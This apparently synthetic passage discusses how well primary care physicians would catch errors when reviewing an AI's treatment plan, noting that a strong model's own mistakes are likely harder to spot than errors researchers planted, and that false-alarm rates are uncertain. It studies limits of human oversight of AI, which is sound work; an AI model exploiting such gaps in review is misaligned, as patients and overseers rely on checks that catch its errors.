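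Reviewing an AI's treatment plan is the closest match to the medical studies, because the overseer may be a primary care physician, and researchers have already compared primary care physicians' diagnoses with specialists'. The physician can't test the plan first, and the patient may take months to get better or worse. Physicians will probably catch mistakes in the medical reasoning no more often than the measured rates, since those come mostly from errors that researchers planted, and a strong model's own errors are likely to be harder to spot. A clinic that tested its physicians and told them what they had missed might do somewhat better.

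The false-alarm rates are a less certain guide, because physicians may learn to trust a good model or replace one good plan with another. The figures also leave out what the physician knows about the patient. For example, a model may prescribe the best drug for the disease as a tablet, but the family doctor will remember that this patient can't swallow tablets.
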